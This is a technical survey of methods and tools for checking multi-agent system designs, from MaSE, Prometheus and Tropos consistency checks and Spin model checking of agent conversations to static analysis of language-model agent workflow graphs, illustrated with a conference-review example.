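# Verifying and validating multi-agent system designs

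## Agent design methods and what it means to check a design

A multi-agent system consists of several interacting programs, called agents, which usually cooperate on problems that none of them could solve alone. Engineers have proposed such systems for industrial process control, air-traffic control and electronic commerce. In *Tropos*, Bresciani, Perini and colleagues list the properties that a program normally needs to count as an agent: autonomy (it acts without step-by-step instructions), social ability (it communicates with other agents and with people), reactivity (it responds to changes around it) and proactivity (it pursues goals on its own initiative).

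A conference management system is a recurring teaching example in this literature. In the version in DeLoach's *The MaSE Methodology*, authors submit papers electronically and get a submission number. Programme committee members divide up the papers, then review them or find outside referees. Reviewers send their reviews to a central collection point, the committee accepts or rejects each paper, and authors send in final versions of accepted papers. Each software agent acts for one of the people involved, such as the committee chair or an author.

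A multi-agent system design must specify which agents exist, what each is responsible for, which messages they exchange and how each agent responds to a message. Engineers record these decisions before they write code, in goal trees, message protocols, state diagrams and structured text. Each of these is a design model, and an agent design method prescribes which models to make and in what order. Because the models overlap, a change to one usually forces changes in others. For example, the same message may appear in a protocol and in the plans of two agents. Padgham, Thangarajah and Winikoff, in *Tool Support for Agent Development using the Prometheus Methodology*, thought it virtually impossible to keep a changing design consistent by hand, which is the main practical reason for using a program to do it.

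### How a BDI agent works

Most checks on plans assume a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent. Beliefs are the information the agent stores about the world, desires (in practice, goals) are the outcomes it works towards, and intentions are the plans it has committed to.

The vocabulary is psychological, but the mechanism is simple. An event arrives, such as a message from another agent or a new goal. The agent looks up the plans whose trigger matches the event, discards those whose context condition is false according to its beliefs, picks one of the rest and carries out its steps. A step may send a message, act on the environment or raise another event, which starts the process again. Padgham and Winikoff, in *Prometheus*, distinguish events from percepts, which are inputs from the environment. If a football-playing robot's camera shows the ball where the robot expected it, that is a percept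 but not an event, because the robot doesn't need to react.

An agent chooses its plans while it runs, so a designer can easily miss a situation that no plan handles. Suppose a reviewer declines a paper, and the agent that assigns papers has two plans for that event. It asks the next reviewer if the list still has names on it, and otherwise refers the paper to the chair. In Padgham and Winikoff's terms, the event is covered (at least one plan always applies) and unambiguous (at most one does). Without the second plan, the event would not be covered, because the agent would do nothing if a reviewer declined when the list was empty. A designer can find this fault by reading the plan descriptions, without running the system.

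### MaSE, Prometheus and Tropos side by side

MaSE, Prometheus and Tropos date from the late 1990s and early 2000s. *Using three AOSE toolkits to develop a sample design* (DeLoach, Padgham and colleagues, 2009), a joint paper by the developers of tools for all three, traces MaSE to object-oriented programming, Prometheus to experience in building BDI systems, and Tropos to requirements engineering, the study of what people need from a system before anyone builds it. These origins account for much of the difference in the diagrams each method requires.

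MaSE (Multiagent Systems Engineering) has two phases and seven steps. In the analysis phase the designer extracts goals from the written requirements and arranges them in a hierarchy, writes use cases and turns them into sequence diagrams, and then defines roles. A role is a function that some agent must perform, with responsibility for particular goals. In DeLoach's conference design, for example, the Assigner role has the goal "Assign reviewers". Each role has tasks, and the designer draws every task as a finite state machine, a set of states with arrows between them that carry messages. The Assigner's task starts when a list of papers arrives from the Partitioner role. It works out a list of reviewers and sends a request to the first. It draws up a new list if the reviewer refuses and moves on to the next request if the reviewer accepts. When the list is empty, it sends the Partitioner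 a message that assignment is complete. As DeLoach describes it, the task waits until a reply comes, so a reviewer who never answers would hold up every remaining paper. MaSE has timers for such cases, but this example seems not to use one.

In the design phase, the designer assigns roles to agent classes. If two roles in different classes exchange messages, those classes need a conversation, which is MaSE's term for a protocol (the permitted order of messages) between two agents. A conversation consists of two state diagrams, one for the agent that starts it and one for the agent that responds. In the remaining steps, the designer defines each agent's internal components and decides how many agents run on which machines. The original agentTool, a design program from Kansas State University, supports all seven steps, but its last version dates from 2001.

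Prometheus has three phases. In the first, system specification, the designer starts by identifying the people and outside systems that will interact with the new system, the percepts it will receive from them and the actions it will take. The designer then writes scenarios, which are example sequences of goals, actions, percepts and smaller scenarios. In the paper-review scenario from DeLoach and colleagues, the system invites reviewers, collects their preferences, assigns papers, sends out the assignments, receives the reports and collects the reviews for each paper. The designer also arranges goals in a tree, where a goal's subgoals are either all necessary (an AND decomposition) or alternatives (an OR decomposition), and groups related goals into roles.

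In the architectural design phase, the designer groups roles into agents, preferring groupings that need few links between agents, and develops the scenarios into protocols that cover every legal run. A scenario records only one acceptable run, so an agent that cannot reproduce it is faulty, but an agent that also does other things may be sound. In detailed design, the designer then specifies each agent's capabilities (modules), plans, events and data.

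Tropos starts earlier than the other two, with an early requirements phase that describes the organisation as it stands, without the planned software. The description covers actors (people, organisations or roles), their goals, and dependencies, in which one actor relies on another to achieve a goal, carry out a plan or supply a resource. In the conference example, the author depends on the programme committee to publish the proceedings, and the committee depends on its chair to manage the conference. A goal with no clear test of success, such as conference quality, is called a softgoal. The late requirements phase then adds the planned system as another actor, and the dependencies between it and the other actors define its requirements.

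In architectural design, that single actor splits into agents, which in Morandini, Dalpiaz and colleagues' *The Tropos Software Engineering Methodology* are a conference manager, a paper manager, a review manager and a proceedings manager. Detailed design specifies the agents' plans and messages, often for a BDI platform, and implementation is the fifth phase. To check that the analysis is complete, Tropos designers confirm that every branch below a goal is closed. In *Requirements Analysis in Tropos*, Bresciani and Sannicolò (2002) propose showing this with ticks that spread from the leaves of the tree up to its root.

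| What the designer is working out | MaSE | Prometheus | Tropos |
|---|---|---|---|
| The organisation without the system | No model | No separate model | Early requirements: actor diagram, goal diagrams |
| What the system should do | Analysis: goal hierarchy, use cases, sequence diagrams, role model, tasks | System specification: percepts and actions, scenarios, goal tree, roles | Late requirements: actor and goal diagrams that include the system |
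| Which agents exist and how they interact | Design: agent class diagram, conversations | Architectural design: agent descriptors, protocols, system overview diagram | Architectural design: actor diagram of agents, goal diagram for each agent, capability table |
| The inside of each agent | Design: agent architecture diagrams | Detailed design: capability diagrams; plan, event and data descriptors | Detailed design: activity diagrams for plans, sequence diagrams for messages, BDI structure |
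| Which machines run the agents | Design: deployment diagrams | No separate model | No separate model |

The methods use the words "actor" and "goal" differently. In Tropos an actor is at first a stakeholder and later also the system itself, whereas in Prometheus an actor is a person or program outside the system that interacts with it. Early goals belong to the stakeholders in Tropos but to the system in Prometheus and MaSE. A Tropos model can therefore record whose wish a requirement serves, which is important when two wishes conflict. An advantage of MaSE is that its tasks and conversations are already state machines, so a program can explore them with little translation. However, Padgham and colleagues object that MaSE treats agents as black boxes and gives no help with designing plans. DeLoach lets the designer pick a BDI architecture, but none of the models in MaSE's seven steps is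 a plan model, so checks on plans have to start from Prometheus or Tropos.

### Verification and validation

Verification means checking that a model has stated properties or agrees with another model. Validation means checking that a model, or the requirements behind it, expresses what the stakeholders want.

Morandini and colleagues' conference design contains a small fault of the kind verification catches. The explanation of the goal diagram assigns the plans Accept and Reject to the goal of managing decisions. The capability table, which should be another view of the same model, lists them under the goal of formatting the proceedings, presumably because of a copying error. A program could find this mismatch by comparing the two, without any information about conferences, but it could not determine which is correct.

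DeLoach's list of requirements has a fault that only validation can catch. DeLoach remarks that agents acting for people might serve their owners at the expense of the conference, for instance by reviewing the owner's own paper, yet nothing in the list forbids this. A designer could derive diagrams from those requirements in which every name matched and every message was answered, and the finished system would still let authors review their own papers unless someone who knows how a conference should work noticed the omission.

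Definitions of validation vary. *Conducting Verification and Validation of Multi-Agent Systems* (Al-Neaimi, Qatawneh and Al Saiyd, 2012) defines it as the assurance that the final product meets the system requirements. Under this definition, a system that faithfully implements a mistaken requirement passes, and nothing can be validated until there is a product, although the paper's list of checks on requirements does include whether the system will satisfy its users' needs. The wider sense of validation, which includes checking against those needs, fits designs better. It also covers a common source of trouble, since Bresciani and colleagues note that many software failures originate in misunderstood requirements. In Tropos, stakeholders review the early models, but informally.

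### Model checking on a small example

Some faults appear only during a run. The usual way to look for them in a design is model checking, which automatically searches every reachable state of a finite model for violations of a stated property. DeLoach's conversation for informing authors is small enough to check by hand. In it, the chair's agent notifies an author's agent that the committee has accepted a paper, and the author's agent answers "accept" if the author can still attend and "decline" if not.

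Give the chair's agent three states (idle, waiting, finished) and the author's agent four (idle, accepting, declining, finished). Assume for simplicity that sending and receiving a message happen in one joint step. A state of the whole system is then a pair, one state for each agent, and a transition is a step from one pair to another. There are 3 × 4 = 12 pairs, but only four are reachable from the start:

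| State | Chair's agent | Author's agent | Possible transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | idle | idle | Notice: to state 2 or state 3 |
| 2 | waiting | accepting | Accept: to state 4 |
| 3 | waiting | declining | Decline: to state 4 |
| 4 | finished | finished | None; this is a permitted end |

Suppose the designer attaches the "decline" arrow to the wrong state, so that the chair's agent can receive a refusal after it has finished but not while it is waiting. The message still has a sender and a receiver, and its name is spelled the same in both diagrams, so comparing names does not reveal the error. A model checker can find it by testing for deadlock, a reachable state in which no agent can take a step and at least one is not in a permitted end state. The checker starts from state 1, lists the states that can follow, and repeats this for each new state until there are no more, testing every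 one. It finds that state 3 is now a deadlock and returns the run that leads there, state 1 followed by state 3, as a counterexample, from which the designer can tell which arrow to move. MaSE tasks have message queues, so there the author's agent would post its refusal and finish, and the chair's agent would wait forever with the message unread, which is also a deadlock.

Freedom from deadlock is a safety property. It requires that something bad never happens, so a finite run is enough to refute it. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for instance that every notice gets a definite answer. If we restore the arrow and add a third reply, "ask me later", which returns both agents to idle so that the chair's agent can send the notice again, no state is stuck any more. But one run now goes from notice to "later" and back to notice without ever reaching state 4.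 This is a livelock, in which agents keep taking steps but never make progress. No finite part of the run proves the fault, because the next reply might always be the definite one, so the counterexample is a loop. If the designer assumes that an author with endless chances to answer will eventually give a definite one (a fairness assumption), the checker ignores the looping run and the property holds.

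Designers state such properties in temporal logic, which adds to ordinary logic a few operators about the order of states in a run:

- "Always p" is true if p holds now and in every later state.
- "Eventually p" is true if p holds now or in some later state.
- "Next p" is true if p holds in the state immediately after this one.

These operators can be combined, so the liveness property above becomes "always, if the chair's agent is waiting, then eventually it is finished". A safety property for the same conversation would be "always, if the chair's agent is finished, the author's agent is finished too". "Next" needs care when several agents run side by side, because an unrelated agent may take the next step. Formal Tropos, a language for adding constraints to Tropos diagrams, uses the same logic.

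The search covers every reachable state, so the computation it needs grows with the number of states. One copy of the toy conversation has four reachable states, ten independent copies running side by side have 4¹⁰, or about a million, and twenty have about a trillion. This growth is called state explosion. General-purpose model checkers such as Spin, which agentTool ran on MaSE conversations, can delay it. Bounded model checking examines only runs up to a chosen length, so a clean result means that no fault occurs within that length.

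### Workflow graphs for language-model agents

Recent work often checks newer agents, in which a language model takes its instructions in ordinary prose. Developers commonly direct these agents with a workflow graph, a directed graph whose nodes are model calls, tool calls (such as a database query or an email), routers that select the next node, and points where a person must give approval. In a conference version, a model call might first draft a decision on a paper. A router then sends doubtful cases to the chair for approval, while clear cases skip this step, and a tool call emails the author. The graph resembles a MaSE task diagram and is finite, so a checker can explore it. It does not specify what the model will write at a node, so the checker treats the router's choice as open and follows both branches. In this example, the checker would quickly find a path on which an author receives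 a decision that no person has approved, but it could not establish whether the draft was fair to the paper.

### Which check finds which fault

Static consistency checks, which take the least effort, examine only how design elements refer to one another, without considering runs. For example, they test whether the messages in a protocol also occur in the plans of the agents that should send and receive them. They also find messages, states, goals, percepts or plans that the designer has declared but that nothing in the design produces, consumes or reaches.

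A conformance check tests whether the runs that one design model allows agree with those that another requires. For example, it can test whether an agent's plans can carry out a scenario from start to finish. One way to run such a check is to translate the models into Petri nets, a graphical notation for concurrent processes.

The basic test of requirements is whether any single run could satisfy all of them. Missing requirements are harder to find because there is no second model to compare the requirements against. A program can generate example runs, but a person has to look at them and notice what is missing.

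| Fault | Example in the conference system | Check that finds it | Models that the check needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatched name | One agent sends "assignment complete" and the other expects "assignments done" | Static consistency check | Any two models that mention the same element |
| Unused element | The paper database stores abstracts that no agent reads | Static consistency check; model checking for states that no run reaches | Data, message, goal and plan descriptors; state diagrams |
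| Deadlock | The chair's agent cannot receive a refusal while it waits | Model checking | Both halves of each conversation, or the full tasks where an agent takes part in several |
| Missing or misordered step | An agent assigns papers before it has collected the reviewers' preferences | Conformance check | Scenarios or protocols, together with the agents' plans |
| Contradictory requirement | Ten papers need three reviews each, but each of the twelve reviewers may take at most two | Search for a run that satisfies every requirement | Requirements in a formal language, such as a goal model with temporal constraints |
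| Missing requirement | Nothing stops authors from reviewing their own papers | Validation by stakeholders, with example runs where a tool can produce them | Actor and goal diagrams, scenarios, or a formal specification |

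## Checking that the diagrams agree and finding unused elements

Design tools run some static consistency checks while the designer is drawing and block edits that fail them. They report other problems later, because an unfinished design always has gaps.

### How the Prometheus Design Tool keeps models aligned

The Prometheus Design Tool (PDT) is a graphical editor that keeps one list of all the agents, goals, plans, messages, percepts and data stores in a design, with a descriptor form for each. Designers can reuse a message in another diagram by picking it from the list, which avoids creating a second message with almost the same name.

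PDT also copies information from one part of the design to another. If the designer assigns a goal to a role and the role to an agent, the tool assigns the goal to the agent too. A goal drawn in the roles diagram also appears in the goal overview, along with its links to subgoals.

Thangarajah, Padgham and Winikoff (2005), in *Prometheus Design Tool*, list five kinds of mistake that the editor prevents:

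- References to things that do not exist. A reference to a new element creates that element, and deleting an element deletes every reference to it.
- Duplicate names. A goal and a plan cannot both be called "Determine Stocks To Buy".
- Links between the wrong types of element, such as a link from one action to another.
- Percepts that appear only inside an agent. A designer cannot connect a percept to a plan unless the system overview diagram also shows that percept entering the plan's agent.
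- Plans that break the agent's declared interface. If an agent only reads a set of beliefs, none of its plans can write to it, and if it only sends a message, none of its plans can receive that message.

When a tool creates elements automatically, a designer who mistypes a name gets a new element and no error message. The designer will notice the mistake only if a later check finds that nothing else uses the new element.

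That later check is a command called Crosscheck, which lists errors and warnings when the designer runs it. In the examples PDT's developers give, internal data that some plan writes but no plan reads causes a warning, and a protocol that does not match the messages the agents send and receive causes an error. The rules are based on the relationships between models that the Prometheus method describes, as Padgham and colleagues explain, and not on a formal metamodel. In 2005 PDT could not yet draw protocols, so designers had to use a separate prototype for those.

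Padgham and Winikoff describe in more detail which models to compare. Each step of a scenario lists the role responsible and the data the step uses, so a program can compare the step with that role's descriptor. An agent's descriptor should agree with those of its roles about data and interactions, and if two roles in different agents interact, those agents must interact too. When a scenario moves to a role whose agent has not yet taken part, the interaction diagram needs a message to that agent from one already involved. Protocols should agree with the interaction diagrams, the system overview and the scenarios.

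The online bookstore in the same paper fails one of these comparisons. Its Welcomer role reads customer information, special offers and customer interactions data, and writes the interactions data. The shop assistant agent includes this role, but its descriptor lists only the user profile and client orders as data it reads, and only the user profile as data it writes. "Customer information" may well mean the user profile, but a program that compares names could not match the two. Special offers are missing from the descriptor. The descriptors were probably abridged to fit a short paper, but a real design could easily contain the same mistake.

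### agentTool III

Consistency checking is more complicated in O-MaSE, the successor of MaSE, because designers can leave models out. DeLoach and García-Ojeda (2010) call MaSE "utterly inflexible" because it prescribed a strict set of models, each building on the last. O-MaSE teams instead assemble their own method from a library of tasks. A team that draws no role model cannot use a rule that compares agents with that model, so the supporting tool, agentTool III, lets designers switch individual rules on and off.

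Each time the designer saves a diagram, the tool compares it with the related diagrams in the project and lists any problems in the way a compiler lists errors in a program. The editor itself also refuses invalid links. DeLoach and colleagues give four of the rules:

- Some role must achieve each leaf goal, meaning a goal with no subgoals.
- An agent that plays a role must possess every capability that the role requires.
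- Every role in the agent diagram must exist in a role model.
- Two agents may share a protocol only if the roles they play also share one.

In the conference design, the tool reported that no role achieved the leaf goal "informAccepted", which should have belonged to the DecisionMaker role. The protocol rule catches a protocol that the designer first introduced while drawing the agents, but not one between two roles that is missing from the agent diagram.

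The tool also checks the method a team has put together. For example, modelling plans requires a refined goal model and either a role model or an agent diagram, so the tool warns a team that schedules this task before those are ready. But few teams are likely to benefit now, because the project is no longer actively supported, according to Kansas State University's *agentTool III* homepage, last updated in April 2013.

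In the comparison by DeLoach and colleagues, Prometheus and O-MaSE have rule-based consistency checks, while Tropos has a separate tool for formal validation.

### The same checks as set and graph operations

PDT and agentTool III use different vocabularies, but a few operations cover most of their rules. Write A − B for the elements of A that are not in B. A checker can then compute the following sets, each of which should be empty in a finished design:

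- Messages sent − messages received, and messages received − messages sent.
- Leaf goals − goals that some plan or role achieves.
- Percepts declared − percepts that some plan handles.
- Data written − data read, and data read − data written.
- Capabilities that a role requires − capabilities of the agent that plays it.

Set differences miss one kind of unused element. Suppose plan A starts only when plan B sends it a message, and plan B starts only when plan A sends one. Both messages have a sender and a receiver, but neither plan can start. To find such cases, the checker draws an arrow from each percept to the plans it triggers, from each plan to the messages it sends, and from each message to the plans it triggers. It then follows the arrows from the percepts and marks everything it reaches. Any plan left unmarked can never start, and any message left unmarked can never be sent. The search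 follows each arrow once, so its running time grows in proportion to the size of the design. Spin can also report unused messages and states, but it has to explore the runs of the system to do so.

### A worked example

In this invented fragment of the conference system, a review manager finds reviewers, and each reviewer has an agent that answers on their behalf.

| Agent | Plan | Trigger | Message sent | Data | Goal |
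|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review manager | Request reviews | Percept "submissions closed" | request | Reads reviewer list | Assign papers |
| Review manager | Record acceptance | Message "accept" | None | Writes assignments | Assign papers |
| Review manager | Store review | Message "review" | None | Writes review file | Collect reviews |
| Reviewer's agent | Answer request | Message "request" | accept or decline | None | Assign papers |
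| Reviewer's agent | Deliver review | Percept "review uploaded" | report | None | Collect reviews |
| Reviewer's agent | Remind reviewer | Message "reminder" | None (it emails the reviewer) | None | Chase late reviews |

The designer has also declared a percept, "review deadline passed", and a leaf goal, "make decisions", that do not appear in any plan.

The plans send "request", "accept", "decline" and "report", and they receive "request", "accept", "review" and "reminder". Comparing the two sets shows that "decline" and "report" have no receiver, and "review" and "reminder" have no sender. A search along the arrows from "submissions closed" reaches Request reviews, Answer request and Record acceptance. A search from "review uploaded" reaches Deliver review and stops there, because "report" triggers no plan. Neither search reaches Store review or Remind reviewer, so both stay unmarked.

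If the checker treats message mismatches as errors and everything else as a warning, which fits PDT's two examples, the full list has four errors and seven warnings:

| Report | Level | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| No plan receives "decline" | Error | No plan for refusals |
| No plan receives "report" | Error | Two names for one message |
| No plan sends "review" | Error | Two names for one message |
| No plan sends "reminder" | Error | No plan for the deadline |
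| No plan handles "review deadline passed" | Warning | No plan for the deadline |
| No plan reads the assignments | Warning | No plan for the deadline |
| Nothing can start Remind reviewer | Warning | No plan for the deadline |
| Nothing can start Store review | Warning | Two names for one message |
| No plan achieves "make decisions" | Warning | Unfinished design |
| No plan reads the review file | Warning | Unfinished design |
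| No plan writes the reviewer list | Warning | Data from outside the system |

Eleven reports come from five causes. Renaming "report" to "review" removes three of the eleven. Adding one plan removes four more. The plan reacts to the deadline by looking up who still owes a review and sending a reminder.

The labels "error" and "warning" do not separate real faults from unfinished work. The missing plan for refusals is a real fault, since a paper whose reviewer declines would never get another reviewer. The missing plan for the deadline is just as serious, but three of its four symptoms are labelled only as warnings. "Make decisions" has no plan because the designer has not reached that part of the design yet. The reviewer list is fine if the chair supplies it, in which case the designer can declare it as external data.

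Whether a gap is a fault usually depends on the stage of the design. A goal without a plan is normal during architectural design and a mistake at the end of detailed design, but a checker that uses only the diagrams cannot determine how far the designer has got. PDT avoids some pointless warnings by running Crosscheck only on request, whereas agentTool III runs its checks at every save and relies on designers to switch off rules that do not apply yet. PDT also lets designers rank scenarios on a five-point scale, then sorts the whole design into essential, conditional and optional parts and fades out those of lower priority. A team can complete the essential part first and treat any gap in it as a fault, while the rest remains unfinished.

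A design can still be incomplete when the checker reports no warnings. The plan for the deadline has to read the review file to see which reviews have arrived, so adding it would remove the warning about that file, even though the decision plans, which need the reviews most, still would not exist. Deleting elements can also clear warnings without fixing the design. If the designer deletes "reminder" and the plan it triggers, a new warning appears because "chase late reviews" now has no plan. If the designer then deletes that goal, the warning disappears, but the system will not chase late reviews. The original check had already wrongly counted this goal as achieved because the plan Remind reviewer names it, although nothing could start that plan. A stricter checker would run the graph search first and count only the plans the search reaches.

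### Declared messages in BDI programs

Agent programs often contain declarations like those in a design. In Jadex, a platform for BDI agents, a file for each type of agent lists its beliefs, goals and plans, and every message it may send or receive. Sudeikat, Braubach and colleagues (2006), in *On the Validation of Belief–Desire–Intention Agents*, wrote a program that reads these files and matches the declarations against one another. Two message declarations match only if one agent sends the message, another receives it, and both declarations agree on properties such as the type of message (for instance, a request) and its vocabulary. The program then draws the possible exchanges as a graph and lists the "orphaned" messages, which have no matching sender or receiver.

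Their example is a team of robots that mine ore on Mars. Sentry robots check suspected finds, production robots dig, and carriers take the ore to base. The developers put a mistake into the declaration of the message that orders a production robot to dig. The sentry's and the production robot's declarations both became orphans, and the graph showed that the two types of robot could not communicate. The robots could presumably still have searched for ore and reported finds, so a test might have shown only that no ore arrived.

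Matching declarations in this way shows that a message could pass between two agents, but not that it ever will. It also assumes a closed system. In an open system, a message that seems to have no sender may come from an agent that somebody else wrote.

The same authors check whether each event that an agent raises for itself triggers a plan. But a Jadex plan can pause partway through to wait for an event, and this wait appears only in the plan's Java code. Unless developers add a note to the code saying which events the plan waits for, the check wrongly reports those events as unused.

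Gilberto Cysneiros and Andrea Zisman wrote rules that link the elements of a Prometheus design to code in JACK, an agent programming language, and that identify missing elements.

### Agentproof and workflow graphs

Developers of language-model agents often have no separate design to check, but their code defines a workflow graph that can be checked instead. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) extracts this graph automatically from programs written with the common toolkits LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google's Agent Development Kit. It labels each node by type, marks the entry and the exits, and classes each edge as direct, conditional, parallel or part of a loop.

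Agentproof then tests six conditions. Let v₀ be the entry node and F the set of exits. Reach(v₀) is the set of nodes reachable from the entry, and RevReach(F) is the set of nodes from which an exit is reachable.

| Check | Condition | Fault it finds |
|---|---|---|
| Exit reachability | F ⊆ Reach(v₀) | An exit that no path from the entry leads to |
| Reverse reachability | Reach(v₀) ⊆ RevReach(F) | A place that a run can enter but never leave for an exit |
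| No dead ends | Every node outside F has an outgoing edge | A step with nothing after it |
| Router shape | Every edge that leaves a router is conditional | A router that does not choose |
| Human gate | At least one node is a human approval | A workflow with no human approval |
| Tool declaration | Every tool node names at least one tool | A tool step whose tool is unknown |

To compute Reach(v₀), the program starts at the entry and repeatedly adds every node one edge away from those it has already found, stopping when it finds no new nodes. For RevReach(F), it does the same from the exits, following the edges backwards. Both searches take time proportional to the number of nodes plus the number of edges. When a check fails, the program tries to show a path through the graph to the problem.

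The paper's example is an email workflow that classifies each message, routes it to a handler for urgent or normal mail, and sends a reply. A developer adds a step that drafts replies to normal mail but forgets to connect it to the sending step. Urgent mail still gets a reply, but normal messages stop at the draft step without any error. Agentproof returns the path from the start through the classifier, the router and the normal handler to the draft step. The reverse search finds two nodes that cannot reach an exit, the normal handler and the draft step. The dead-end check flags only the draft step, where the edge is missing. A test would reveal this fault only if it included a normal email. Checking the same graph with Spin would require a hand-written model of about 60 lines.

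Among nodes that a run can reach, reverse reachability already covers dead ends, since no path leads from a dead end to an exit. However, none of the six conditions tests whether every node is reachable. A tool step that nothing leads to is unused, but it passes all six if it names its tool and has an edge to a later step. Similarly, an approval step that nothing leads to satisfies the human-gate condition. Agentproof offers a stronger human-gate check as an option. The developer lists sensitive tools, and the program deletes all the human nodes from the graph and searches again from the entry. If it can still reach a sensitive tool, some path avoids human approval.

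Xavier and colleagues tested the program on 18 workflows of 5 to 12 nodes, which they wrote themselves and deliberately seeded with typical mistakes. Five had a structural defect: two had dead ends, one had an unreachable exit, one had a badly formed router and one had a tool step with no tool. Ten had no human approval step. These figures measure whether the program finds planted defects and, as Xavier and colleagues point out, don't show how common such defects are in practice.

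The 55% needs even more caution, because a system such as a brainstorming assistant may not need human approval. The reported precision of this check, 0.75, excludes arguable cases. With one false alarm, that implies three clear violations and six cases on which people could reasonably disagree.

The structural checks are fast enough at this size. They took 0.07 milliseconds on an artificial graph of 100 nodes, 4 milliseconds on 1,000 nodes and 105 milliseconds on 5,000. The time grew faster than the theory allows, since the checks took about 57 times as long on 1,000 nodes as on 100. The reported cause is an inefficient scan of the edges in two of the checks, which a programmer could fix.

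Extraction is a bigger worry because Agentproof recognises a human approval step in LangGraph programs by looking for "human" in its name. It would treat a step called "manager sign-off" as a model call and raise a false alarm. Worse, a model call named "humanise reply" would presumably count as human approval, which could hide a missing approval step. The extractors found nodes and edges without error in 27 test cases, but those cases used simplified stand-ins for the toolkits, so the result may not carry over to real projects.

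Agentproof can also check rules about the order of steps, such as requiring a human review after each drafted email. It turns each rule into a small state machine and searches all combinations of graph node and rule state. On one workflow, this search found a missing review that ten random runs did not find. However, the paper's state machine for this kind of rule records a violation only when a second draft appears before any review, so a run that drafts one email, skips the review and ends would pass. The search also follows branches that a router's conditions would rule out in practice, and the authors have not measured how many false alarms this causes.

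### What commercial platforms check

Most developers use whatever checks their platform provides. *Composing Verifiable Conceptual Models via Building Blocks* (Flandre, Nwala and Giabbanelli, June 2026) compares what ten platforms check before a workflow runs. It examines whether each platform checks that the inputs and outputs of connected steps fit together (schema checks), lets the developer test constraints on an agent's behaviour, and looks for coordination problems between agents, such as an agent that no message can reach.

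| Platform | Schema | Behaviour | Coordination between agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vellum | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rivet | Yes | Yes | No |
| LangGraph | Yes | No | Yes |
| CrewAI | Yes | No | Yes |
| AWS Bedrock AgentCore | Yes | No | No |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | No |
| Claude SDK, Google's Agent Development Kit, DSPy, AutoGen | No | No | No |

No platform covers all three, and four have none of them. Only LangGraph and CrewAI examine the connections between agents, the kind of check PDT offered in 2005. The table is a rough guide, since elsewhere the paper credits DSPy and a Google tool with partial checks of interfaces. Nine of the ten platforms check workflows while they run, and AutoGen relies mainly on human approval and running code in isolation. However, a filter that reads messages during a run does not detect that the graph has no edge from the draft step to the sending step.

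Flandre and colleagues propose twelve rules, using content moderation on social media and Wikipedia as the test case. Some are ordinary consistency checks, such as requiring every connection to carry a message type that the receiving step accepts. Others need information about what the steps mean. One requires the system to combine several sources of evidence before it changes an account's status, so that it does not punish a user twice for one post. Another requires that a user can still reach the appeal process after a sanction. If a ban stops a user from writing on any page, including the appeals page, the diagram contains an appeal step that banned users cannot use.

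Such rules require the designer to label each step by function (observing, planning, enforcing and so on) and declare the data it reads and changes. This is more work than Agentproof requires and resembles filling in the descriptors of a Prometheus design.

In a test on 48 workflows, half of them correct and half with one to three planted errors, the rules found every error. They also gave the expected result on all 168 variants in which the researchers split or merged agents without changing the logic. Because the researchers planted exactly the violations that the rules describe, these perfect scores show that the program implements the rules correctly. It is still unknown how many faults in real workflows would break one of the twelve rules.

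### Evidence that static checks reduce errors

The evidence for the older tools comes mostly from the people who built them. Padgham and colleagues used PDT in their own research, and their students used it for assignments in a course on agent design. They write that the students' systems improved substantially after the course adopted a well-defined method, and that the design documents became noticeably better after the students began using PDT. They report no error counts or comparison group. PDT also generates documents and fills in parts of the design automatically, so better documents do not show that Crosscheck caught mistakes.

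A proper experiment on Crosscheck was feasible. The Prometheus group ran what DeLoach and colleagues call a thorough user study of a different tool, a debugger that compares a running system with its design, and found that it substantially helped users detect errors. A similar study of Crosscheck could give two groups the same faulty design, let only one group use the command, and count the faults each group finds.

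Some indirect evidence suggests that such checks would find many problems. Experts in the methods published both the bookstore descriptors and the Tropos conference design, yet a simple comparison reveals a mismatch in each. In the Tropos design, two plans belong to different goals in different models. For language-model agents, Flandre and colleagues cite an analysis by Pan and colleagues of 1,642 recorded runs, which attributes 44.2% of the problems to poor system design. The share that a static check could prevent must be smaller, because that category includes ambiguous prompts, which such a check cannot detect.

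### A design that passes every check and still deadlocks

Suppose the designer repairs the review system and then adds two plans for the end of the reviewing period:

- The review manager's plan, Close reviewing, starts when the deadline passes. It waits for the message "discussion open" and then sends "reviews ready".
- The chair's agent has a plan, Open discussion, that starts when the chair logs in. It waits for "reviews ready" and then sends "discussion open".

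Each message has one sender and one receiver, and the names match. Each percept triggers a plan, each plan serves a goal, and the graph search reaches both plans directly from the percepts. Every set difference is empty. But once the deadline has passed and the chair has logged in, each agent waits for the other's message before sending its own, so both are stuck before finishing. The checks miss this because they record which messages a plan sends and receives, but not their order.

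Workflow graphs can contain a similar fault. For example, a router might send each paper to either a plagiarism check or a statistics check, followed by a summary step that waits for results from both. Every node lies on a path from the entry to the exit, so the graph can pass all six of Agentproof's conditions. But when the workflow runs, the router picks one branch, and the summary step waits forever for the other. Agentproof's graph has no way to mark a step that waits for all of its inputs, so the program cannot distinguish this workflow from one whose summary step needs only one result.

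## Finding deadlocks in the messages between agents

Finding a deadlock like the one between the review manager and the chair's agent requires exploring the system's runs. Several agent projects have done this with the model checker Spin, which reads models written in its own language, Promela.

In *A Formal Methodology and Technique for Verifying Communication Protocols*, Lacey (2000) worked out how to check MaSE conversations this way and built a trial module for agentTool. The module translated a conversation's two state diagrams into Promela, ran Spin and highlighted the faulty state or transition in the diagram. Besides deadlocks, it reported syntax errors, messages and states that no run uses, and non-progress loops. A non-progress loop is Spin's version of a livelock, a cycle containing no state the modeller has marked as progress.

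An agent that takes part in several conversations can get stuck even if each conversation is sound by itself, so *Verification of Agent Behavioral Models* (Lacey and DeLoach, 2000) applies the method to whole MaSE tasks.

### From a task diagram to a Promela model

The designer first draws each agent's task as a state diagram. The label on an arrow can name a message that triggers the move, a condition that must hold (a guard) and messages to send during the move. This first version is abstract because it doesn't specify how many agents take part. In Lacey and DeLoach's example, one announcement goes to "bidders", which could mean one bidder or many.

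The second step makes the diagram concrete by replacing "bidders" with a list, such as bidder 1, bidder 2 and bidder 3, after agentTool prompts the designer for the number of recipients. The manager must now track who has answered, so the concrete diagram has true-or-false variables for each possible bid that record, for instance, whether the bid has arrived and whether the bidder has heard the result. The guards change to match, so "there are still bids on the list" becomes "bidder 2 has bid and has not yet heard the result". In 2000, agentTool could not yet rewrite the guards automatically, so the designer had to help with this step.

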